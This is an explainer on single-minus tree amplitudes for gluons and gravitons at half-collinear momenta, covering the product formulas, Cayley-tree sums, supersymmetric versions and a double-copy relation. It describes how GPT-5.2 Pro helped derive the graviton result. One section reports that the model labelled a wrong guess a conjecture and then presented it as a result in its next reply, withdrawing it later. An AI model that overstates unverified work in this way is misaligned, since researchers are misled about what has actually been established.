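| 1 | 1 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 140 | U₁ − U₀ = 756 − 616 |

The first two products add up to 756, and so do the last two.

So far the argument covers only small ωₛ. The analyticity assumption extends the result to the whole chamber, because analytic functions that agree in a small region of a connected chamber agree everywhere in it. Relabelling the gravitons then gives the formula for the other orders of z̃.

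### Why the added graviton must be soft

If ωₛ is too large, the shift can carry a graviton across a wall, and the identity can fail. With the same ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4) and z̃ = (0, 5, 6, 20, 7.75), the momenta are in the decay region and M = 31 × 16 × 14 = 6,944. For s = 1, adding λ̃₁ to λ̃₃ moves graviton 3 from z̃ = 6 to z̃ = 3, past graviton 2. The true four-graviton amplitude at the new position is 570, and using it in the identity gives 7,532. The polynomial from the original chamber equals 374 there, and using that value gives the correct 6,944.

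Wall crossings also matter for the regular pentagon, which lies outside the decay region and has no soft graviton. With the full shifts, the identity gives about 1.52, while the recursion gives 1.64.

### Walls and other regions

Guevara and colleagues do not know whether the symmetry also determines M outside the decay region. The identity itself can still hold there. Take

ω = (1, 1, 1, 0.1, −3.1),  z̃₁ = 0, z̃₂ = 1, z̃₃ = 5, z̃₄ = 4

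with momentum conservation fixing z̃₅ ≈ 2.06. Two outgoing gravitons now lie on each side of z̃₅, so the product formula does not apply. The identity with s = 4 gives

M = ½(0.4×23.2 + 0.3×26.24 + 0.1×27.52 + 0.6×24) = 17.152

and the sum over Cayley trees gives the same number. One example does not prove the identity for the whole region. Even a general proof would not be enough, because the induction starts from a soft graviton and analyticity carries the result only as far as the nearest wall. Any chamber that does not border on a soft limit would need a rule for crossing walls.

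Such a rule would have to include terms that the derivation leaves out. The generators differentiate M repeatedly, and the second derivative turns the kinks in M into delta functions, so the soft expansion contains extra terms exactly at a wall. Guevara and colleagues mention these terms in a footnote and ignore them, which is safe for the induction because a sufficiently soft graviton never moves the others across a wall.

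## How the result was found and checked

The graviton formulas are an adaptation of the gluon paper, in which Guevara and colleagues had derived the same kind of recursion for gluons in a fixed colour order. They used it to write out the stripped gluon amplitude A for up to six gluons. Writing sg[12] for the sign of [12], they found A₁₂₃ = sg[12] for three gluons and

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg[12] sg[34] + sg[23] sg[41])

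for four. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms.

When one gluon is ingoing and the others are outgoing, these expressions factorise, and the pattern up to six gluons suggests a formula for any number. If gluon n has negative helicity, it reads

A₁…ₙ = ∏ₘ₌₁ⁿ⁻² ½(sg[m, m+1] + sg[n, 1…m])

where [n, 1…m] is the sum of the brackets of n with gluons 1 to m. Each factor is +1, −1 or 0, and so is the product.

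According to the gluon paper, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured this formula, a new internal OpenAI model then proved it, and the authors checked it by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion. As with gravitons, only V̄ survives, and for gluons it is a single chain in the colour order. Each link contributes half the sum of sg[m, m+1] and the sign of [n, 1…m], which equals sg[m, m+1] if the two signs agree and zero if they don't.

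The amplitude takes all three possible values in the earlier four-particle example, with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2). It is 1 for the colour order 1234, −1 for 1324 and 0 for 1243. Every other order is a rotation or reflection of one of these.

Guevara and colleagues list five properties that a gluon amplitude must have. It must not change when the colour order is rotated, and reversing the order must multiply it by (−1)ⁿ. If one gluon is inserted in turn at every position in the order of the others, the resulting amplitudes must add up to zero, because that combination describes a photon, which does not couple to gluons. In the example the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The Kleiss–Kuijf relations extend this rule to more complicated combinations of orders, and Weinberg's soft theorem fixes the limit in which one gluon has very little energy. None of these properties is obvious from the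 recursion. Guevara and colleagues say they verified them by explicit calculation, but leave the details to a later paper.

### From signs to absolute values

The gluon paper had said that the construction would extend to gravitons. The main change is one extra power of a square bracket at each vertex. An edge between gluons i and j has the factor [ij]/((pᵢ + pⱼ)² + iε), whose delta-function part is proportional to [ij]/|[ij]|, which is only a sign. For gravitons the numerator is [ij]², so the delta-function part is proportional to |[ij]|.

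| | Gluons | Gravitons |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex in the recursion | [A,B] | [A,B]² |
| Groups that can combine | Neighbours in the colour order | Any two |
| Current at generic momenta | One chain | Sum over Cayley trees |
| Contribution of an edge to V or V̄ | Sign of [uv] | Absolute value of [uv] |
| Stripped amplitude within a chamber | A constant integer | A polynomial of degree n − 2 |
| Symmetry | Rotations, and reflections up to a sign | All permutations |
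| Soft factor of particle s | ½(sg[s−1, s] + sg[s, s+1]) | Half the sum of the absolute values of [sj] |
| Conditions for the product formula | One ingoing gluon | One ingoing graviton and one outlier |

The soft factors for gluons and gravitons differ because a soft gluon in a colour-ordered amplitude couples only to its two neighbours, whereas a soft graviton couples to every other particle.

### What the researchers gave the model

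According to OpenAI's announcement, written by Lupsasca, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding gravity amplitudes, and the model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem and drafted a paper. By the same account, most of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up.

OpenAI (2026) also published a 110-page transcript, which gives more detail. The researchers first pasted in the source of the gluon paper and told the model to study its two appendices. They then gave it the Berends–Giele recursion for gravity, with its squared bracket and its sum over all splits. The recursion is equivalent to the sum of the Feynman diagrams, so the researchers had supplied a large part of the physics. They also told the model to replace the colour identities with full permutation invariance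 and to check the soft theorem.

From there GPT-5.2 Pro did most of the algebra, and the researchers chose the direction. They first asked for the general recursion, before specialising to any region, then for an explicit check of the step that puts the last graviton on-shell, and then for the four- and five-graviton amplitudes. In its replies, the model wrote P_S² as a sum over the edges of a tree, defined V and V̄, and derived the formula with set partitions. It also proved that V vanishes when there is one ingoing graviton.

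The researchers next asked the model to simplify V̄ with the matrix-tree theorem, which it had brought up earlier. The model answered that the theorem did not apply, because the weight of an edge depended on the rest of the tree. The researchers then asked whether some further condition would give a simpler case, and suggested a particular ordering of the z̃'s. After about 20 minutes, the model found the outlier condition, the increasing trees and the product formula in a single reply. It also proved the formula for this case.

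The displayed thinking times of the ten main replies, including the first draft of the paper, add up to just under five hours. There may also have been other attempts, since a label partway through marks the conversation as a branch of another one, called "GR FROM SCRATCH". According to OpenAI, the derivation from Lw₁₊∞ symmetry came from later work with the model. In the graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues credit both GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal model with a significant role at every stage, but they do not specify who did what as precisely as they did for gluons.

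### A wrong guess that passed two tests

GPT-5.2 Pro's first formula for the decay region was wrong. It summed the product of |[ij]| over all Cayley trees on all n gravitons. The model explicitly labeled the formula a conjecture, but presented it as a result in its next reply.

The guess satisfied both conditions in the prompt. It is permutation invariant because a sum over all trees is the same for every labelling. It also gives the soft theorem in the form the researchers had supplied, for the same reason as the MHV tree formula. But a tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges, while the stripped amplitude contains products of n − 2 brackets. The guess gives 3[12]² instead of |[12]| for three gravitons, and 1,278 instead of 24 for the four-graviton example.

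Leaving out graviton 4 corrects the number of brackets, but the answer is still wrong because the three trees on gravitons 1, 2 and 3 add up to 4 + 20 + 5 = 29. The step functions are needed to remove the third tree, which contributes 5. After deriving V̄, the model reached this conclusion itself and withdrew its guess.

Other errors were smaller:

- The first version of the general recursion divided all n gravitons into blocks. Only the n − 1 positive-helicity ones should be divided, and the model corrected this when it worked out small cases.
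- The researchers had left a factor of ½ out of the soft theorem. The model's four-graviton calculation produced the ½, and they included it in their later instructions. The model's suggestion for removing it, which was to double every M, would not have worked, because both sides of the theorem would double.
- In the on-shell step, the model dropped a delta function as redundant and compared this to ignoring an overall constant δ(0), which is infinite. The step is sound only because momentum conservation supplies that delta function.
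- The draft used the square of the gluon prefactor for gravitons, with ⟨rk⟩² in the denominator where the published formula has ⟨rk⟩³.

The rescaling test reveals the last error. Multiplying λₖ by c scales the draft's prefactor by c⁻² and the delta function by c⁻¹, which gives c⁻³ instead of the required c⁻⁴. This error did not affect M, because every ⟨ri⟩ equals 1 in the frame used for the calculations.

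### How much each check establishes

The derivation from the Berends–Giele recursion is the strongest evidence for the product formula. It starts from the Feynman rules with the usual iε and proves the formula for any number of gravitons in the decay region. Anyone who accepts those rules can follow each step without relying on the model or on OpenAI's account of how it was used.

The second derivation uses Lw₁₊∞ symmetry instead of summing diagrams, so a mistake in handling the Cayley trees would not affect it. It is a weaker proof, however, because it makes two extra assumptions. The matrix-theory paper derives the same product in a third way, but relies on a conjecture.

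Outside the decay region, permutation invariance is a more useful test because it can reveal missing block terms, as in the earlier five-graviton example. But a wrong formula can also be symmetric, as the model's first guess was.

Agreement with the known three-graviton amplitude fixes the starting point and overall size of M, and this check was enough to rule out the first guess. But it does not test the mechanism that makes amplitudes with more gravitons nonzero, because the three-graviton amplitude needs no iε term. The four-graviton amplitude is the simplest test of that mechanism, and other physicists have since obtained it in different ways.

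### Supersymmetric versions

In March 2026 Brandhuber and colleagues constructed versions of both amplitudes for theories with the most supersymmetry possible. These are 𝒩 = 4 Yang–Mills theory for gluons and 𝒩 = 8 supergravity for gravitons, where 𝒩 counts the supersymmetries. They did most of their calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 Extended, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and state that they confirmed all of them themselves.

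A superamplitude is a single expression that contains the amplitudes of all particles related by supersymmetry. In 𝒩 = 8 supergravity, each particle i has eight extra variables ηᵢ, which anticommute, meaning that exchanging two of them changes the sign of their product. In a term without any ηᵢ, particle i is a graviton of helicity +2. Each ηᵢ lowers the helicity by ½, so a term with all eight describes a graviton of helicity −2, and terms with one to seven describe the graviton's supersymmetric partners.

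The single-minus superamplitude is

𝓜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ × Δ/(⟨r1⟩²…⟨rn⟩²) × M̃ × δ²(⟨r1⟩λ̃₁ + … + ⟨rn⟩λ̃ₙ) × δ⁸(⟨r1⟩η₁ + … + ⟨rn⟩ηₙ)

Here Δ contains the collinear delta functions, and M̃ is the fully rescaling-independent version of M mentioned earlier. The delta function of an anticommuting variable is the variable itself, so the last factor is a product of eight sums. The term with all eight ηₙ therefore has the coefficient ⟨rn⟩⁸.

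The formula passes the rescaling test. Multiplying any λₖ by c multiplies Δ by c⁻², and the denominator contributes another c⁻², giving the c⁻⁴ required for a positive-helicity graviton. For graviton n, the factor ⟨rn⟩⁸ contributes a further c⁸, giving the required c⁴.

The supersymmetric Ward identity from the old proof allows these amplitudes to be nonzero. In the frame where all the λ's are equal, it requires only that the n-graviton amplitude equal the one with two gravitinos, up to a sign. Brandhuber and colleagues find the corresponding result for 𝒩 = 4, where the amplitudes for gluons and all their partners are equal in that frame.

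For three and four gravitons they give

M̃₃ = |⟨r1⟩[12]⟨2r⟩|

M̃₄ = ½(|⟨r1⟩[12]⟨2r⟩⟨r3⟩[34]⟨4r⟩| + the same for the pairings 13, 24 and 14, 23)

When every ⟨ri⟩ is ±1, these are the stripped amplitudes in the graviton paper. The three-particle superamplitude also agrees with the known one for 𝒩 = 8 supergravity.

The authors say that permutation symmetry and the scaling of M̃ fix both expressions up to an overall factor. For four gravitons, another condition seems to be necessary. The sum of the squares of all six brackets has the same symmetry and scaling, but the soft theorem excludes it because it does not vanish when one graviton becomes soft. For five or more gravitons, they take the stripped amplitude from the graviton paper, so the 𝒩 = 8 result is not an independent test of the general recursion.

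Their main result concerns gluons. In 𝒩 = 4 Yang–Mills theory, one can write the momenta as the sides pᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ of a closed polygon with corners xᵢ. Dual superconformal symmetry includes inversions of these corners. At half-collinear momenta, an inversion multiplies the expression inside each sign function by a positive number, so the signs and the stripped gluon amplitude stay the same. An inversion would change an absolute value, so the argument does not carry over directly to gravitons.

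### Gravitons from gluon amplitudes

In April 2026 Mattia Serrani and Evgeny Skvortsov of the University of Mons called the gluon result a "powerful observation" and extended it to other theories. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* rederives the three- and four-gluon amplitudes by solving the field equations of self-dual Yang–Mills theory step by step. Their lightcone calculation of the four-graviton amplitude is described above.

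In the derivation, one sign in the four-gluon term sg[12] sg[34] comes from the delta function for momentum conservation and the other from the propagator. Replacing ε with εα, where α can depend on the momentum of the internal line, allows for other propagators and changes the term to α sg[12] sg[34]. The Feynman propagator has α = 1, while the advanced and retarded propagators, which select one direction of time, have α equal to plus or minus the sign of the energy. The term's sign and momentum dependence therefore vary with the propagator.

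Serrani and Skvortsov also show how to obtain the amplitudes of every self-dual theory, including gravity and theories with particles of spin greater than 2, from those of self-dual Yang–Mills theory. They use the Del Duca–Dixon–Maltoni expansion, in which the full gluon amplitude is a sum over colour orders. Each term is a colour-ordered amplitude multiplied by a chain of structure constants, the coefficients in the commutators of the colour algebra. To get the amplitudes of another self-dual theory, they replace the colour algebra with a different one, found by dividing that theory's vertex by the gluon vertex.

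For gravity this ratio is [A,B]²/[A,B] = [A,B]. The replacement is the algebra of area-preserving maps described earlier. Keeping particle 1 first and particle n last, the relation for five particles is

M₁₂₃₄₅ = Σ [1,a][1a,b][1ab,c] × A₁ₐᵦ𝒸₅

where a, b and c run over the six orders of 2, 3 and 4.

This relation is a good test because the gluon formula needs only one ingoing particle and no outlier, so it also covers momenta for which the graviton product formula fails. The earlier example of such a failure has ω = (1, 1, 1, 1, −4) and z̃ = (0, 2, 5, 9, 4).

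| Order of the outgoing particles | Product of brackets | Gluon amplitude | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −320 | −1 | 320 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | −128 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 520 | 1 | 520 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 72 | −1 | −72 |

The total is 948, the same as the sum over Cayley trees. In the decay-region example with z̃ = (0, 1, 2, 9, 3), the nonzero contributions are 72, 68, 256 and 360. They add up to 756, which matches the product 12 × 9 × 7. For four gravitons, one can use the Schouten identity to show that the relation reproduces the closed form with its three absolute values at all half-collinear momenta.

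Brandhuber and colleagues had noticed that the change from signs to absolute values looked like a double copy, but could not identify the two copies. In this construction, one copy is the single-minus gluon amplitude and the other is the chain of square brackets. For three gravitons, multiplying sg[12] by [12] gives |[12]|. For more gravitons, the sum over orderings combines the signs and brackets in the same way, and some of its terms can be negative.

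## What the amplitudes say about gravity

The single-minus tree amplitudes of Einstein gravity are also the tree amplitudes of self-dual gravity, a much simpler theory that Penrose solved classically in 1976. Guevara and colleagues present their result as the answer to a puzzle about how many gravitons can scatter at tree level in this theory, given that its classical solutions are so complicated.

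### Self-dual gravity

A spacetime is self-dual if its curvature tensor R satisfies

R = i⋆R

where ⋆ replaces one antisymmetric pair of indices by the complementary pair. This condition implies Einstein's vacuum equations, so every self-dual spacetime is also a solution of general relativity. It contains gravitational waves of positive helicity only. Because of the i, every self-dual metric in ordinary spacetime is complex unless it is flat. In Klein space the condition is R = ⋆R, and curved solutions can be real.

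Plebański showed that a single function φ is enough to describe such a metric. In lightcone coordinates u, ū, w and w̄, the metric differs from the flat one only by second derivatives of φ with respect to u and w. Miller gives the equation for φ and the action it comes from:

□φ = (κ/2){∂ᵤφ, ∂_wφ}

S = −∫d⁴x φ̄(□φ − (κ/2){∂ᵤφ, ∂_wφ})

Here □ is the wave operator, and the braces are a Poisson bracket in u and w. The field φ describes positive-helicity gravitons and φ̄ negative-helicity ones. Varying φ̄ gives the equation for φ. Varying φ gives a linear equation for φ̄, so negative-helicity waves travel through the curved spacetime that the positive-helicity waves create, without changing it. Strictly speaking, the spacetime is self-dual only when φ̄ = 0.

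The cubic term in the action is the plus-plus-minus vertex from the earlier proof. Every tree built from this vertex has exactly one external minus leg. Joining that leg to one of the plus legs makes a one-loop diagram whose external legs are all plus, so no minus leg is left to close a second loop.

| Amplitude | Self-dual gravity | Einstein gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-minus tree | Same as Einstein gravity | Zero at generic momenta for n ≥ 4 |
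| Tree with two or more minus labels | No diagrams | Generally nonzero |
| One-loop all-plus | Same as Einstein gravity | Nonzero |
| One-loop with a minus label | No diagrams | Generally nonzero |
| Two or more loops | No diagrams | Diagrams exist |

The two theories agree on the one-loop all-plus amplitudes because every diagram for them comes from closing up a single-minus tree.

Self-dual gravity is a four-dimensional theory of quantum gravity without infinities, which makes it attractive as a toy model. Guevara and colleagues think a complete solution of the quantum theory may be within reach. However, the theory is not realistic, because its Hamiltonian is not self-adjoint. It is therefore not unitary, which means that probabilities need not add up to 1. Unitarity would relate amplitudes with more loops to products of amplitudes with fewer, but here the one-loop amplitudes are nonzero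 and all higher-loop amplitudes vanish.

### Rich solutions and missing amplitudes

Tree amplitudes should contain the same information as the classical theory, so those of self-dual gravity should encode the huge variety of curved spacetimes that Penrose's construction produces. Physicists had sometimes stated that these amplitudes stop at three gravitons, and Guevara and colleagues ask how so few could encode so many solutions. They answer that there is a half-collinear amplitude for every number of gravitons. In their gluon paper, they say only that the new amplitudes potentially resolve the same puzzle for self-dual Yang–Mills theory.

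To judge this answer, one needs to know how a classical solution is related to an amplitude. Miller starts with a sum of weak plane waves, one for each positive-helicity graviton. A single plane wave solves the equation for φ exactly. When there are several, the Poisson bracket multiplies them together, and the products drive new waves whose momenta are sums of the original ones. Solving order by order gives an expansion called a perturbiner. In the frame λᵢ = (1, zᵢ), waves 1 and 2 generate the term

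−(κ/2) × [12]/⟨12⟩ × (wave 1)(wave 2)

The coefficient is the off-shell current J(1, 2), up to constants. The same is true for any number of waves, so the currents contain the complete perturbative solution.

An amplitude contains only the coefficient of the pole 1/p² from the earlier proof. The pole appears because solving the wave equation means dividing each driving term by p², the square of its total momentum. Since p² = 0 is also the condition for a free wave, a driving term with p² = 0 is in resonance, like a push on a swing at its natural frequency, and produces a new free wave.

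The four-graviton example shows the difference. With z = (0, 9t, 3t, 4t) and the usual λ̃ spinors, the first three waves have a total momentum of −p₄, which is massless. Their Cayley trees add up to

T(1,2,3) = −2/(27t²) − 10/(9t²) + 5/(27t²) = −1/t²

so the solution contains a nonzero term in which all three waves interact. But the three driving terms at this momentum are proportional to 9/t, −24/t and 15/t, and they cancel. The waves distort one another where they overlap, yet for nonzero t they generate no additional free wave.

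This removes much of the puzzle, because a classical solution can be complicated even if its amplitudes are zero. The current has a value away from its poles. Miller takes roughly this view in notes from August 2026, which derive the currents and the symmetry that generates the solutions. Miller remarks that the integrability behind both also makes the tree amplitudes vanish. The table of amplitudes in the notes lists the single-minus trees as zero except for three gravitons, and a footnote adds that they are really distributional and cites the 2026 papers. The table and footnote are consistent because the table describes generic momenta.

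### What the new amplitudes add to the solutions

At t = 0 the driving terms no longer cancel. With the iε included, they add up to −24iδ(t), so there is a resonance. A set of exact plane waves almost never has t = 0, but any realistic wave is a superposition of many momenta. If the superposition covers a range of t that includes zero, the delta function contributes a finite amount. Smooth waves in Klein space can therefore scatter, even though almost every choice of individual momenta gives zero amplitude. Any list of amplitudes that keeps only their rational parts omits this effect.

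The plane-wave calculation in the matrix-theory paper recovers the amplitudes at the edge of the decay region from one exact classical solution. But a plane wave is one of the simplest curved spacetimes, because all its gravitons move in the same direction. Penrose's construction also covers waves that cross and distort one another.

Rebuilding the general solution would require a similar calculation for an arbitrary area-preserving map in Penrose's construction. One would have to find how waves scatter in the resulting spacetime, expand in the number of gravitons, and obtain the stripped amplitude M at every order. The general recursion gives these values of M for all half-collinear momenta away from the walls. One would then have to show that the sum over all orders converges for waves of finite strength. Even this would only relate the waves at the boundary of spacetime. The metric in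 the interior also depends on the off-shell currents.

The choice of propagator is a further difficulty. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* points out that any two propagators differ by a solution of the free wave equation. Switching propagators changes the free wave added at each order, and so changes which solution corresponds to a given set of starting waves, but the full set of solutions should stay the same. The amplitudes do change, and the four-graviton amplitude is zero when only principal values are used. The variety of classical solutions therefore cannot by itself require that amplitude to be nonzero.

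Guevara and colleagues also note that Lw₁₊∞ generates both Penrose's solutions, starting from flat spacetime, and the decay-region amplitudes, starting from the three-graviton amplitude. The parallel is suggestive, but nobody has yet derived one construction from the other, and the symmetry acts in different settings. In Miller's version for classical solutions, one adds a graviton by moving its z around a loop that encloses the z's of all the others, whereas in the half-collinear amplitude all the z's are equal.

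### Physical reach

These results do not change the predictions for real gravitons in ordinary spacetime. Real half-collinear momenta are parallel there, so all the square brackets vanish too, and the formula, if applied, would give M = 0.

Brandhuber and colleagues state that the amplitudes are nonzero only on a measure-zero set of momenta and do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the quantities that experiments measure. The stronger reason they do not contribute is that real, non-parallel momenta in ordinary spacetime never belong to this set. Measure zero alone would not make an amplitude irrelevant, because the delta function for momentum conservation also vanishes almost everywhere, and every cross section depends on it.

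The paper answers the objection that such amplitudes are useless by pointing to the three-particle amplitude. No experiment in ordinary spacetime could measure that amplitude directly either, but it is the indispensable starting point for the BCFW recursion, which builds amplitudes that do describe physical processes.

The reply shows that unphysical momenta are no reason to dismiss the new amplitudes, but it does not show that they have a use similar to that of the three-graviton amplitudes. BCFW builds the physical graviton trees from three-graviton amplitudes alone and does not use single-minus amplitudes with four or more gravitons. For gluons, Guevara and colleagues write that the structural role of single-minus amplitudes remains to be understood.

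### How much was known before

Both papers' abstracts say single-minus amplitudes were "often presumed to vanish". This fairly describes how many physicists used the old result, but there were two important exceptions.

Physicists had known for decades that the three-particle amplitude is nonzero, but they had not recognised that it belongs to a family of amplitudes, one for every number of particles.

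The other was Witten's 2003 remark about gluons, which Guevara and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, that single-minus tree amplitudes sit at a point in twistor space. It identified where such an amplitude could be nonzero but did not give its value for four or more particles. An amplitude that is zero everywhere would also satisfy the condition.

The 2026 papers gave these values, first for gluons and then for gravitons. The older proofs are still valid, so the papers correct only a statement that people had repeated without its conditions.

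### One-loop amplitudes

Earlier arguments that one-loop single-minus and all-plus amplitudes contain no logarithms assume that single-minus trees vanish. Cutting an all-plus loop in two gives either two single-minus trees or an all-plus tree and an MHV tree. If single-minus trees are not zero, the cut into two of them could in principle produce a logarithm.

Nonzero single-minus trees do not invalidate the proof at generic external momenta. A cut that could produce a logarithm has at least two external gravitons on each side. A single-minus tree on one side is nonzero only if all its λ spinors are parallel, including those of the external gravitons. At generic momenta no two external λ spinors are parallel, so the tree vanishes. Any correction from these cuts would have to appear at special external momenta, where nobody has worked out the one-loop amplitudes as carefully.

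In Miller's summary, the low-energy divergence of a one-loop graviton amplitude is the tree amplitude times a sum of terms sᵢⱼ ln(−sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ = ⟨ij⟩[ij]. At half-collinear momenta, every sᵢⱼ is zero, so each term in the sum is zero too, even though the single-minus tree amplitude can be nonzero. If the formula still holds there, the divergence vanishes. The formula for gluons has an additional term without a factor of sᵢⱼ, so the same argument doesn't show that the gluon divergence vanishes.

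Brandhuber and colleagues suggest looking for signs of the new trees in the rational one-loop amplitudes. Their interest comes from Bardeen's 1995 proposal that the one-loop all-plus amplitudes in self-dual Yang–Mills theory are an anomaly, a sign that quantum effects break the symmetries that make the classical theory solvable. Costello later found a concrete version, in which the four-gluon all-plus amplitude prevents physicists from formulating the quantum theory on twistor space the way they can formulate the classical one. If the classical theory also has nonzero trees, an account of the anomaly should include them.

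Bern, Dixon, Perelstein and Rozowsky proposed a formula for the one-loop all-plus amplitude with any number of gravitons and checked it directly for four, five and six. Miller still describes the general formula as a conjecture. The new amplitudes do not immediately help to prove it, because closing a single-minus tree into a loop requires the two joined legs to be off-shell, and the 2026 formulas put every leg on-shell.

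### Twistor strings, celestial holography and the double copy

Twistor string theory calculates amplitudes from curves in twistor space. Brandhuber and colleagues propose to work out this description for single-minus amplitudes, where the curve is a point. Klein space is a natural setting because the change from momentum space to twistor space is an ordinary Fourier transform there. The hard part will probably be M. For gluons, they tried a related method, an integral over a space called a Grassmannian, which gave all the universal factors but none of the sign functions in the stripped amplitude.

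Celestial holography aims to describe scattering in four dimensions by a two-dimensional theory on the celestial sphere or torus. According to Miller, twistor theorists have sought a two-dimensional description of classical self-dual gravity for decades. If the tree amplitudes are zero, such a theory has only loop-level scattering to reproduce. The half-collinear amplitudes would give it tree-level scattering to reproduce as well. An integral called a Mellin transform converts amplitudes to celestial variables by replacing the energies ωᵢ with other labels. For gluons, Guevara and colleagues report that in some sectors this integral gives Lauricella functions, which generalise the hypergeometric function to several variables.

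The most specific proposal involves chiral higher-spin gravity, a self-dual theory with massless particles of every spin. Such theories have long seemed trivial in flat spacetime because general theorems appear to forbid any scattering. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* finds half-collinear amplitudes in this theory too. In negatively curved spacetime, physicists have related higher-spin gravity to simple theories called vector models, and the paper suggests that the new amplitudes supply what was missing for a celestial version of this relation. The paper establishes that the amplitudes exist but only speculates about the dual theory.

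A double copy would have more direct consequences for gravity, since it would give graviton amplitudes from the simpler gluon ones. The usual Kawai–Lewellen–Tye relations are hard to apply here because they multiply two gluon amplitudes, and both would contain the same collinear delta functions, whose product is undefined. The relation described in the previous section avoids this by combining one set of gluon amplitudes with products of square brackets. It therefore works for self-dual gravity, but it does not yet extend to the distributional parts of other amplitudes in Einstein gravity, such as the MHV ones.
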